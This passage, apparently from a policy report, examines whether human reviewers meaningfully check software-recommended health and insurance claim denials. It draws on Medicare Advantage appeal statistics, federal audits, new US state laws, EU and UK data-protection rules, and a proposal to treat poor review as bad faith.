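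A log of opened files records only whether a reviewer opened the medical record. If she denied a request without opening the record, she relied on whatever the software showed her. But opening a file takes one click, and reviewers who know that their employer tracks this will open the record whether or not they read it.

Two cases from a federal audit show what such a log could and could not reveal. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which looks for waste and abuse in Medicare, described the first in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). An insurer refused Botox for a patient with incontinence, citing a lack of information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, although it already had those records. A log might have shown that the reviewer never opened them.

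In the other case, a medical director refused an MRI for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment. Medicare's rule on MRIs has no such requirement, and the auditors' panel of physicians found the scan necessary. A medical director could read the whole file, confirm that the six weeks of treatment were missing, and still reach the wrong decision, with no sign of the error in the review time or the log.

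### What 98% agreement can mean

Suppose two insurers each report that their reviewing doctors agree with 98% of the software's recommended denials (the figures are invented). At the first insurer, 20 of 1,000 recommended denials are wrong, and the reviewer finds all 20. At the second, 200 of 1,000 are wrong, but the reviewer signs every denial unless the patient's own doctor calls to complain. Twenty doctors call, each about a wrong denial, and the reviewer reverses those 20 but leaves the other 180 in place.

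Both doctors have an override rate of 2%, and all their overrides are correct. An auditor who checked only the overrides would give both a perfect score, even though the first doctor leaves no wrongful denials in place and the second leaves 180.

If the insurer gave each of the two doctors ten recommendations it knew to be wrong, with no phone calls to help, the first doctor would probably catch nearly all of them and the second none. Ten cases are enough for a rough test, since even a doctor who catches only half of all errors would miss all ten less than once in 1,000 tries. Planting such cases in the ordinary queue is one possible remedy for weak review.

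Someone independent has to supply the right answers, because if an insurer used its own past decisions, a doctor who repeated its mistakes would pass the test.

### Nursing facility denials in June 2024

Two reports that HHS OIG published in June 2026 give the best recent figures on appeals. They cover 19 Medicare Advantage insurers with 86% of the program's members, according to Healthcare Dive. One of them, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

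naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

The reversal rate of about 95% covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Out of 1,000 denials at these rates, patients appeal 180, and the insurers reverse 171 and uphold nine. Nobody appeals the other 820. Suppose for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. If all 820 unappealed denials were correct, 171 of the 1,000 were wrong, or about 17%. If all 820 were wrong, the total is 991, or about 99%.

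If *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong is 0.171 + 0.82*u*. If half of the unappealed denials were wrong, then 58% of all denials were. The share reaches 95% only if people who didn't appeal were wrongly denied about as often as those who did.

Even at 17%, the bottom of the range, about one denied patient in six should have been approved the first time. According to Healthcare Dive, HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied necessary care to "some enrollees", but said it could not determine from its data whether particular denials were inappropriate.

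### Why insurers reverse their own denials

Some reversals probably did not correct a mistake by the first reviewer, because appeals often bring new documents. For example, a reviewer may correctly find that nothing in the file shows a need for daily skilled care, even though the patient needs it. A second reviewer may then approve the stay after the hospital sends the therapist's notes. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, similarly told HHS OIG in a reply that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors.

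If new documents explained half of the reversals, and the first reviewers had decided those cases correctly on the file they had, the range for reviewers' mistakes would be about 9% to 91%. If new documents explained all of the reversals, the lower end would be zero.

The original documents may have been adequate even when an appeal succeeds with new ones. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later after the doctor appealed and sent more information. The auditors' physicians found that the original request had already contained enough to justify the scan.

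An insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to the patient. If it upholds the denial, the case can go to an outside contractor called the independent review entity. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that losing there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public score of plan quality. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny freely and reverse the decision whenever someone appeals.

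UnitedHealth's figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. The company received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and overturned the denial in 99.7% of them, so it upheld about one in 330. That could happen if the first decisions were very poor or if missing documents arrived in almost every case. It could also happen if the company approved appeals almost automatically, in which case an appeal would get no more review than a rubber-stamped denial. Healthcare Dive attributes the 95% overall rate largely to UnitedHealth, but the other insurers must still have overturned about 92% of the denials appealed to them.

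Concern about ratings can't be the whole explanation, because insurers uphold most appealed denials of rehabilitation hospital stays, where the same threat of outside review applies. Those stays cost insurers more to cover, and the denials may also be easier to defend.

### Rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals

The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers these more expensive settings. In the table, the range for wrong denials again assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

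| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible share of denials that were wrong | Reversed denials per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 21 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 72 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 84 |

Appealed denials were overturned at a much higher rate for nursing facilities than for the two kinds of hospital. But insurers reversed three to four times as many denials per 1,000 requests for the hospitals, because they denied far more requests and patients appealed more often. A regulator who looked only at overturn rates would start with nursing facilities and might overlook the hospitals, where more patients had to appeal to get an approval.

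Overturn rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. These rates alone aren't enough to judge the first decisions, because they also depend on how each insurer handles appeals. The insurer with 14% may have made careful first decisions or stubbornly defended bad ones, while the one with 86% may have made poor first decisions or treated appeals more fairly than its competitors did.

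naviHealth denied 68% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term care hospitals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Both rates were higher than those of other contractors and of insurers that did their own reviews.

### Who appeals

A patient, a representative or a doctor can appeal a denial, but many have little time to do it. Someone who needs post-acute care is usually still in the hospital, often with a daily charge. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average. A family may prefer to take the patient home rather than wait.

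People appealed more often when the care was more expensive. Appeal rates were lowest for nursing facility stays, for which traditional Medicare paid an average of about $16,000 in 2023, higher for rehabilitation hospital stays (about $24,000) and highest for long-term care hospital stays (about $43,000). When more money is at stake, a hospital may be more willing to help with the paperwork, and a family may be less able to pay the bill itself.

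If people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, unappealed denials are wrong less often than appealed ones. But a patient who is confused, alone or very ill may have a strong case and never appeal. Appeal statistics don't show which effect is larger.

HHS OIG's overturn rates count only insurers' reversals of their own denials. The independent review entity, or judges and officials at later stages, may still reverse a denial that the insurer upheld. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites a finding by Medicare's payment advisers that roughly half of the prior authorization appeals reaching the independent review entity concerned rehabilitation hospitals. We would expect this if insurers concede nearly all nursing facility appeals and contest the rest.

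One patient can also produce several appeals. Gary Bent, the retired professor whose coverage naviHealth ended repeatedly, won two appeals and lost the third. His case would count as a 67% overturn rate, although he lost his coverage within days. In a July letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients received another denial after winning an appeal, and how soon. Those figures would show how often a successful appeal ends the dispute.

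### Predicting which denials patients will appeal

UnitedHealthcare noticed that its overturn rates were high. The working group that met in December 2022 to discuss machine learning for naviHealth met again on January 9, 2023. The Senate subcommittee obtained an email summarizing the second meeting, with a reference to a "high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for post-acute care.

Part of the group's response was to collect better information at the start. About 15% of naviHealth's requests still came through UnitedHealthcare's main website, and an employee said naviHealth's own checklist made staff much less likely to have to ask the hospital again for missing details. If incomplete files were causing denials, better information would help patients whether or not they would have appealed.

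The group ended by deferring the question of whether the company could train a model on past appeals, use it to flag similar new cases, and learn what the company might do in the clinical review "to change the outcome of the appeal." That phrase could mean approving deserving patients sooner or writing denials that are harder to overturn. The emails do not show that the company built such a model.

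A model of this kind could improve an insurer's appeal statistics without helping anyone who doesn't appeal. The earlier 1,000 denials led to 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If the model identifies 120 of the 171 in advance and the insurer approves those requests at once, 880 denials, 60 appeals and 51 reversals remain. The appeal rate falls from 18% to about 7%, and the overturn rate from 95% to 85%. The 120 patients get care without having to appeal, but the insurer still denies the same 820 people who never appeal, including any it denies by mistake.

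### An audit of individual files

For its 2022 audit, HHS OIG randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials, appealed or not, from those that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It dropped three as ineligible. Medical coding specialists checked the requests against Medicare's rules, and physicians read the records when the question was medical need.

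HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests, or about 1,630 in one week, met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). The insurers reversed only about a fifth of these denials within three months. In the sample, they reversed every one that someone appealed.

The inspector general earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials in 2014–2016. That figure covers different years and includes refusals to pay for care already given, so it isn't directly comparable with 13.3%. Still, the same insurer could have both rates. If patients appeal 40 of 1,000 denials and win 30, the overturn rate is 75%, even if 133 of the 1,000 denials were wrong.

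The audit's method probably missed some wrongful denials. If the first physician thought the care unnecessary, HHS OIG normally accepted the denial. If the first physician thought it necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the denial counted against the insurer. But some of the denials it did count may have been within the rules. The auditors asked what traditional Medicare would have covered, and Medicare's guidance at the time was too vague for them to say whether insurers could use stricter criteria.

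The sample was too small for separate estimates by type of care, so the 13.3% can't fill the gap in the 2024 nursing facility figures. HHS OIG also audited denied payment requests for care already given and estimated that 18.1% should have been approved. Most of the wrongful denials in the sample came from staff mistakes or badly programmed systems. One insurer's software failed to send certain claims to a person and chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, which made the therapist appear to be outside the network. The insurer said the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

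### The alleged 90% error rate

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) in the lawsuit over nH Predict alleges in its first paragraph that UnitedHealth knows the program "has a 90% error rate". Paragraph 38 gives the basis for this number, alleging "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. The legal phrase "upon information and belief" means that a party believes something but does not claim to know it firsthand. BenefitsPRO (2023) described the 90% as the reversal rate only for appeals heard by judges.

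The complaint also includes the figure that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so a reversal rate could establish little here. If both figures were right, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials and win about 1.8 of those appeals, and nobody would have checked the other 998 denials. The 0.2% is also a poor guide to these patients because, like the same figure in the Cigna lawsuit, it comes from marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

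A reversed denial also does not prove that the forecast was wrong. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, and that estimate could be accurate even if coverage ended wrongly, for example because a medical director cut off payment before the predicted date. To find the tool's error rate, a researcher would have to decide how large a miss counts as an error, then compare the estimates with how long patients actually needed care. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

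LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, written after the 2026 reports, makes a similar mistake with the 97% overturn rate for naviHealth. It treats the rate as a sign of how often contractors' algorithms or AI tools "get the decision wrong", but the rate covers only appealed denials of admission to a facility. UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the month that HHS OIG examined. If that is true, the rate can't measure nH Predict's accuracy.

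### The claim that AI denies 16 times as often

The American Medical Association's *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* says that AI tools "have been accused" of denial rates up to 16 times higher than is typical, and cites the 2024 Senate report. The North Carolina Medical Society's *AMA survey physicians say prior authorization stands in the way* makes the stronger claim that the Senate found AI denied claims up to 16 times more often than human reviewers did.

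Senate staff found that in 2022 Humana denied requests for post-acute care at more than 16 times its denial rate for all prior authorization requests. Both rates could include decisions made with and without software, so the difference between them doesn't show what effect software had. The staff also wrote that their evidence did not show how far Humana used automation or predictive technology to deny requests.

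Humana denied about 24.6% of requests for post-acute care, compared with 22.7% at UnitedHealthcare and 25.9% at CVS, based on the request numbers and denial rates in the report's appendix. Its high ratio of post-acute to overall denial rates therefore isn't a sign that it was unusually strict about post-acute care. The ratio was only about three at the other two companies. Humana's was so high mainly because it denied only around 1.5% of all requests, while UnitedHealthcare denied 7.6%. If Humana had refused more scans and operations, its ratio would have fallen.

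None of the figures on denials and appeals isolates the effect of AI. naviHealth denied more nursing facility requests than other contractors, but it also had different clients, patients, rules and staff. According to the senators' letter, it denied requests from members who already lived in nursing homes more than three times as often as requests from other members. By its own account, naviHealth had dropped its special restrictions on these residents' requests seven months before these denials. The higher denial rate for residents could come from a program, reviewers' habits or residents' medical needs.

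To isolate the software's effect on reviewers' decisions, an insurer would have to randomly assign similar requests to reviewers who see its output and reviewers who don't, then have independent doctors judge both sets of decisions. Medicare's planned data collection won't provide this comparison. KFF reports that CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed data by plan and type of service and expects to require it from 2027, but the data won't be available for several years. HHS OIG also wants the data to identify the contractor. That would make it easier to find companies with unusual denial rates, but it would not show what the software recommended or whether the reviewer had seen the recommendation.

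## What the law requires of the human reviewer

US laws increasingly require a person to take part when a health insurer denies care on medical grounds, but they differ in what that person has to do. Some only forbid denials made by software alone. Others require the reviewer to have certain qualifications, consider the patient's own history, or use independent judgment, and some also require written reasons or audits. A law can set strict credentials for reviewers without requiring them to open the medical record.

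Most of these laws are new. KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven laws enacted that year but omits an eighth, from Indiana. Several take effect only in 2027 or 2028.

### Bans on denial by software alone

In Iowa, an insurer may use AI for the initial review of a prior authorization request. Under the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026), AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity.

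It is unclear how much the word "sole" requires of the reviewer. Suppose software recommends a denial and a doctor approves it without opening the record. The insurer could argue that the denial rests on both the software and the doctor's decision. The patient could reply that the doctor had no reason of her own, so the software's output was the only basis. A court might accept either reading.

Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have barred AI from making the final decision without prior review by a "qualified human professional". As Mondaq (2026) points out, the bill did not require that professional to exercise independent judgment or prohibit reliance on the AI's output. A reviewer who agreed with every recommendation would have complied. The bill would, however, have let the state's insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of AI at any time.

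The bill did not pass. FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026) lists its last action as a referral to the House Rules Committee on February 11, and the session ended in May. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) still described the bill as pending in July, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that nearly all of the state's AI bills stalled, with a law on AI in schools among the few exceptions.

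### Who may deny care

Georgia's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, prohibits software from issuing an adverse determination until a person or review company has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". The software may not "supersede the judgment" of that peer.

"Participates" could describe a cardiologist who studies the whole record or one who answers a single question from a nurse. The ban on superseding the cardiologist's judgment protects a patient if the cardiologist disagrees with the software and the insurer wants to deny the request anyway, but not if the cardiologist agrees with the software without looking at the record.

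Iowa is much more specific about credentials. If a physician requests the care, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty, with the training to treat the patient's condition, may deny it. The insurer must send the requesting physician a written attestation of the reviewer's board certifications, expertise and education. National Law Review gives July 1, 2026, as the law's effective date, but the reviewer rules apply only to requests made on or after January 1, 2027.

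A specialist may be harder for software to mislead, as the most experienced radiologists were in the mammography study. But those radiologists could see the images, whereas Iowa's law doesn't explicitly require a reviewer to consider the relevant medical records until an appeal, which a different doctor must handle.

### What the reviewer must read

Since 2024, federal rules have required a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any Medicare Advantage denial on medical grounds. Under CMS's February 2024 guidance, an insurer may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024) explains that the decision must rest on the individual patient's condition, as supported by clinical notes, the patient's history and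 the treating physician's recommendations.

These rules were not yet in effect when UnitedHealthcare ended Gene Lokken's coverage in 2022. They would forbid an insurer to stop paying on day 17 just because a program had predicted a 17-day stay, but would still let it use the prediction to choose the date of the review, which can affect how long coverage lasts.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar standard to state-regulated health plans. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which took effect on June 11, 2026, uses almost the same words.

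Washington's rule goes further than Iowa's rule for first denials, since a doctor who sees only two billing codes can hardly consider a patient's history. But it doesn't specify how much of the history the doctor must read. An insurer could argue that a doctor considered the history by reading a one-page summary written by a language model, even if the summary left out the fall that made the patient unsafe at home.

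Both states also bar the software itself from basing its determination "solely on a group data set", but this rule may have little effect. An insurer could argue that nH Predict complies because it starts from the patient's own details, even though its forecast is based on how long other people stayed.

Indiana's House Bill 1271, in force since July 1, covers a narrower problem called downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill. According to Mondaq, an insurer may not rely solely on an automated tool to downcode a claim on medical grounds unless an employee or contractor has first reviewed the patient's medical record. Unlike Iowa, Indiana specifies what the reviewer must read but does not require medical training, so a reviewer could read the whole record and still not understand why the billed service was necessary.

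A Louisiana bill would have required a licensed physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign every adverse determination. The state Senate withdrew the bill on May 28.

### Independent judgment

From January 1, 2027, the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) will require anyone who denies a preauthorization request on medical grounds to exercise "independent medical judgment" and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". National Law Review interprets "any other source" to include AI.

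The requirement to exercise independent judgment goes further than a duty to read the file. A doctor who reads the whole record but always accepts the software's recommendation has arguably not exercised independent judgment. The law makes an exception for a reviewer who consults a specialist, presumably so that a general practitioner, for example, can defer to a cardiologist about a heart operation.

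Utah doesn't define independent medical judgment or explain how an insurer could prove it. The new text also doesn't require the insurer to hide the software's recommendation until the doctor has formed her own view. The recommendation could anchor a doctor who sincerely believes she judged the case for herself.

Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025) requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Two nearly identical Pennsylvania bills would go further and require a provider to read the patient's records, document the assessment and exercise judgment independent of any AI recommendation. The Pennsylvania House tabled its version in May 2026.

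The table compares what five of the new state laws require for a first denial or, in Indiana, for downcoding. "Not specified" means the new provisions contain no such requirement, though older state rules may.

| State | Who must take part | Patient's record or history | Independence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | A clinical peer | Not specified | Software may not supersede the peer's judgment | January 1, 2027 |
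| Indiana | Any employee or contractor | Must review the record | Not specified | July 1, 2026 |
| Iowa | A physician in a similar specialty, if a physician made the request | Required only on appeal | Not specified | January 1, 2027 |
| Utah | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Not specified | Required | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | A licensed physician or health professional | Must consider the clinical history | Not specified | June 11, 2026 |

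### Reasons, disclosure and audits

Iowa requires the reviewer to sign a statement giving the specific reasons for a denial and the criteria behind it. Utah requires a "detailed and specific explanation". These reasons help a patient write an appeal, and a doctor who has to sign them may look more closely at the case. They are less useful as evidence of how the doctor reached the decision, because a language model can draft a specific explanation for a denial that nobody has examined.

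Utah insurers will also have to tell the regulator, doctors and patients if they use AI to review requests. Alabama's law, in effect since October 1, requires insurers to certify every year that they review their AI tools for accuracy. Washington insurers must report what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI helped to produce, according to National Law Review. That percentage could show how much an insurer relies on AI, but not how often its doctors disagree with it.

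Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system for utilization review at any time, as KFF notes, and Nebraska has a similar rule. Washington's law allows audits of an insurer's "policies and procedures" for using AI. A policy may instruct doctors to read every record, but an auditor would also need logs and individual files to check whether they do.

The NAIC's model bulletin, adopted in December 2023, covers every kind of state-regulated insurance, including car and home. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin states that existing laws apply to decisions made with AI, that insurers should adopt written policies and controls, and that regulators may ask how insurers test and audit their systems, including those bought from vendors. It is not a statute and does not require a person to review each denial.

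The bulletin tells insurers to match their controls to the risk of each use, and one factor in that risk is how far people are involved in the final decision. This is sensible if those people catch mistakes, but if they only approve what the software recommends, their presence could make a risky system look safer and seem to justify weaker controls.

Colorado's SB 21-169 bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. According to Mondaq, the law includes machine learning that "informs human decision making", so an insurer cannot avoid the law by having an employee make the final decision. In October 2025 Colorado extended its detailed rules from life insurers to car and health insurers, which had to comply fully by July 2026.

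### Denials outside these laws

The Utah and Washington rules for reviewers, and Iowa's rules for first denials, cover requests made before treatment, so they would not apply to a denial through PxDx, which Cigna uses after treatment. California's law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. KFF says that nearly all state laws on the subject concern medical necessity, so an insurer may still let software reject a claim on the grounds that the plan excludes the service.

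A larger gap comes from ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. An employer can buy a policy from an insurer or "self-insure", which means paying for its workers' care itself and usually hiring an insurance company to process the claims. States can regulate the policies that employers buy, but ERISA exempts self-insured private plans from most state insurance law. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

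Washington State requires a doctor reviewing a request for an operation to consider the patient's clinical history if the patient's employer buys a policy from an insurance company. If the employer insures its workers itself, the doctor can deny the request without following that rule, even when the same insurance company issues the patient's card and the same doctor does the review.

ERISA, the federal law that governs most private employer health plans, requires a "full and fair" review of denied claims. When a patient appeals, the Department of Labor's regulation forbids the plan to defer to its original decision. The person who decides the appeal must be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and must consult a health professional if the dispute depends on medical judgment. These rules for appeals help only patients who file one. KFF notes that the government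 has not explained what "full and fair" means when a plan uses AI.

State rules generally don't reach Medicare Advantage either, because federal standards override most state regulation of those plans.

Outside health insurance, states have proposed similar rules with less success. Florida's House Bill 527 would have let insurers use AI to assist in claims handling, but not as the sole basis for a claim decision. The bill died in the Rules Committee in March 2026. A New Jersey bill would stop insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). It was still a proposal in September.

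Even if New Jersey enacted the bill, it might not help a driver whose insurer pays too little, because a low valuation is not a denial.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that have them. In 2026 the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws.

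According to HPPR, the White House had given no sign as of June 2026 that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. A draft bill in the House had drawn strong criticism from members of both parties. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state laws, though the threat of a lawsuit puts pressure on states.

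State laws on human review of insurance claims may be safer than other state AI laws from being overridden by federal law. The administration has said it would leave alone state laws that protect consumers, which could include these. Since 1945, the McCarran-Ferguson Act has also shielded state insurance laws from federal statutes that don't specifically relate to insurance. A general federal law on AI might therefore leave them in place, but Congress could override them by making the law apply specifically to insurance.

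### European law and the SCHUFA judgment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to insurers of every kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An insurer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the insurer relies on a contract or on consent, the customer can demand that a person intervene, give their side and contest the result. The limits on automated decisions are stricter when they use health data.

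The word "solely" is as hard to interpret here as it is in American laws, but European regulators have explained it more fully. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 rule out human involvement that is only a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated even though a person signed it.

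In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave the bank a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it disclosed only general information and argued that it merely supplied the score, while the bank made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do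 so.

The same reasoning could apply to insurance claims. Suppose an outside company gives each claim a fraud score, and the insurer's staff refuse nearly every claim that scores above 90. Calculating the score might then be the automated decision, even though an employee signs each refusal. The test depends on how much the score influences the outcome, regardless of the score's quality. Courts would still have to decide how much influence is enough.

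### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. In insurance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. This includes much of the software that underwriters use, but the list does not cover claims handling or any car or home insurance.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

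The Act is broader than most American rules because it covers the design of the software and the reviewer's position in the company as well as the individual decision. An underwriter who couldn't reject a recommendation without missing her targets might not have the "support" that the Act requires. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since the students in Skitka's experiments followed wrong instructions even after warnings.

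The duties for these insurance systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027. For claims software and other uses outside the high-risk list, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, asked insurers in an August 2025 opinion based on existing insurance law to provide human oversight in proportion to the risk.

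### The British test of meaningful involvement

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

Under the Act, companies also no longer need to fit most automated decisions into the GDPR's three exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. A customer who receives a significant automated decision has the right to information about it, to comment on it, to obtain human intervention and to contest it. A British car insurer therefore has more freedom to refuse a claim automatically, as long as it offers these safeguards. If it says that a person decided,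 it has to show that the person's involvement was meaningful.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations on the subject. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It also warns that automation bias, or a system too opaque to interpret, can make a review meaningless. The regulator is reviewing this guidance because of the new Act.

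### Enforcement

KFF describes one US case that came close to testing whether review was adequate. The Department of Labor sued a large company that processes claims for employers' plans, alleging that it automatically denied claims in bulk without evaluating whether the care was necessary for each patient. The department said this breached the company's fiduciary duty and ERISA's rules on claims. The company agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients for improperly denied claims.

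The case shows that the government can act against bulk denials without an AI-specific law, since the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. But the department alleged that no person had reviewed the claims, so the settlement did not have to address how much review is enough. The judge in the Cigna lawsuit came closer to that question, but he was ruling on allegations.

Iowa's commissioner will have a strong sanction for insurers that break the state's new rules. A review company can lose its authority to conduct utilization review if the commissioner finds a pattern of violations. To use this power against careless review, the commissioner would have to show that the carelessness broke the law. That would be easier if a company used an unqualified doctor than if a qualified doctor signed without reading the file.

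### Schwarcz's case for treating poor review as bad faith

Schwarcz proposes that courts deal with the problem through the law of bad faith, which lets policyholders recover more than the unpaid claim when an insurer treats them unreasonably. But in nearly every state, a policyholder can't win a bad faith case unless the insurer reached the wrong result. Only a few states, including Washington, appear to allow a claim over poor handling when the denial was correct.

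Schwarcz argues that a denial without meaningful human review does harm even if it is correct. The argument draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people care about fair treatment separately from whether they win. They want to tell their side to someone who can respond and who is respectful, neutral and well-intentioned. A homeowner who uploads photographs of her burned kitchen to a portal that no person reads has supplied information without being heard.

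Courts could treat a heavily automated denial as evidence that the insurer was reckless about whether it owed the money, or follow the few states that let policyholders sue over the process alone.

The second option would be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that software denies 1,000 claims without real review, 950 of them correctly, and courts award each person $500 for the unfair process. The insurer would pay $500,000, including $475,000 to people whose claims it was right to deny. Other customers would probably pay some of that through higher premiums. Insurers would also face more class actions, because everyone whose claim went through the same system could raise the same questions about how it worked.

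Schwarcz accepts that bad faith law can raise prices but considers the increase justified if customers are treated more fairly and trust insurance more. Competition is unlikely to produce the same result, because people buying a policy can't find out how an insurer uses AI to deny claims. Schwarcz also observes that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper coverage for customers who accept fully automated decisions.

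Another objection is that human review could make decisions less accurate, since people sometimes reject good advice from software. This matters less if people review only the denials that software recommends, because a reviewer can then cancel wrongful denials but can't add any.

Another problem for the proposal is that much of the research on fair treatment measures how fairly people feel an institution has treated them. A policyholder usually can't see whether anyone reviewed her claim, so an insurer could make her feel more fairly treated by having a sympathetic adjuster call her, even if the adjuster had no power to change the software's decision. To protect more than that feeling, courts would have to examine what the adjuster was able to do.

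Schwarcz acknowledges that this is hard because meaningful review is "a quality of cognition, not of procedure". CMS did not define meaningful review in its Medicare Advantage rule, and Schwarcz writes that the 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna might technically satisfy the agency's later guidance. None of the state laws sets a minimum time for a review or protects a reviewer from retaliation for disagreeing with the software. Schwarcz expects courts to begin with extreme cases, in which reviewers lacked the time, information, authority or incentive to disagree, and to work out the rest gradually.

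The proposal would not help most people with health insurance, where the evidence of automated denial is strongest. More than 150 million Americans have health coverage through an employer. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that ERISA bars state bad faith claims over such benefits, including when the employer buys the policy from an insurer. A patient with employer coverage can sue for the benefits the plan owes, but not for damages over how the insurer handled the claim.

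## Ways to make human review a real check

Insurers and regulators can change what a reviewer sees before she decides, and test whether she catches mistakes, without waiting for courts to define meaningful review. Researchers disagree about whether such changes can work well enough to justify relying on reviewers at all.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

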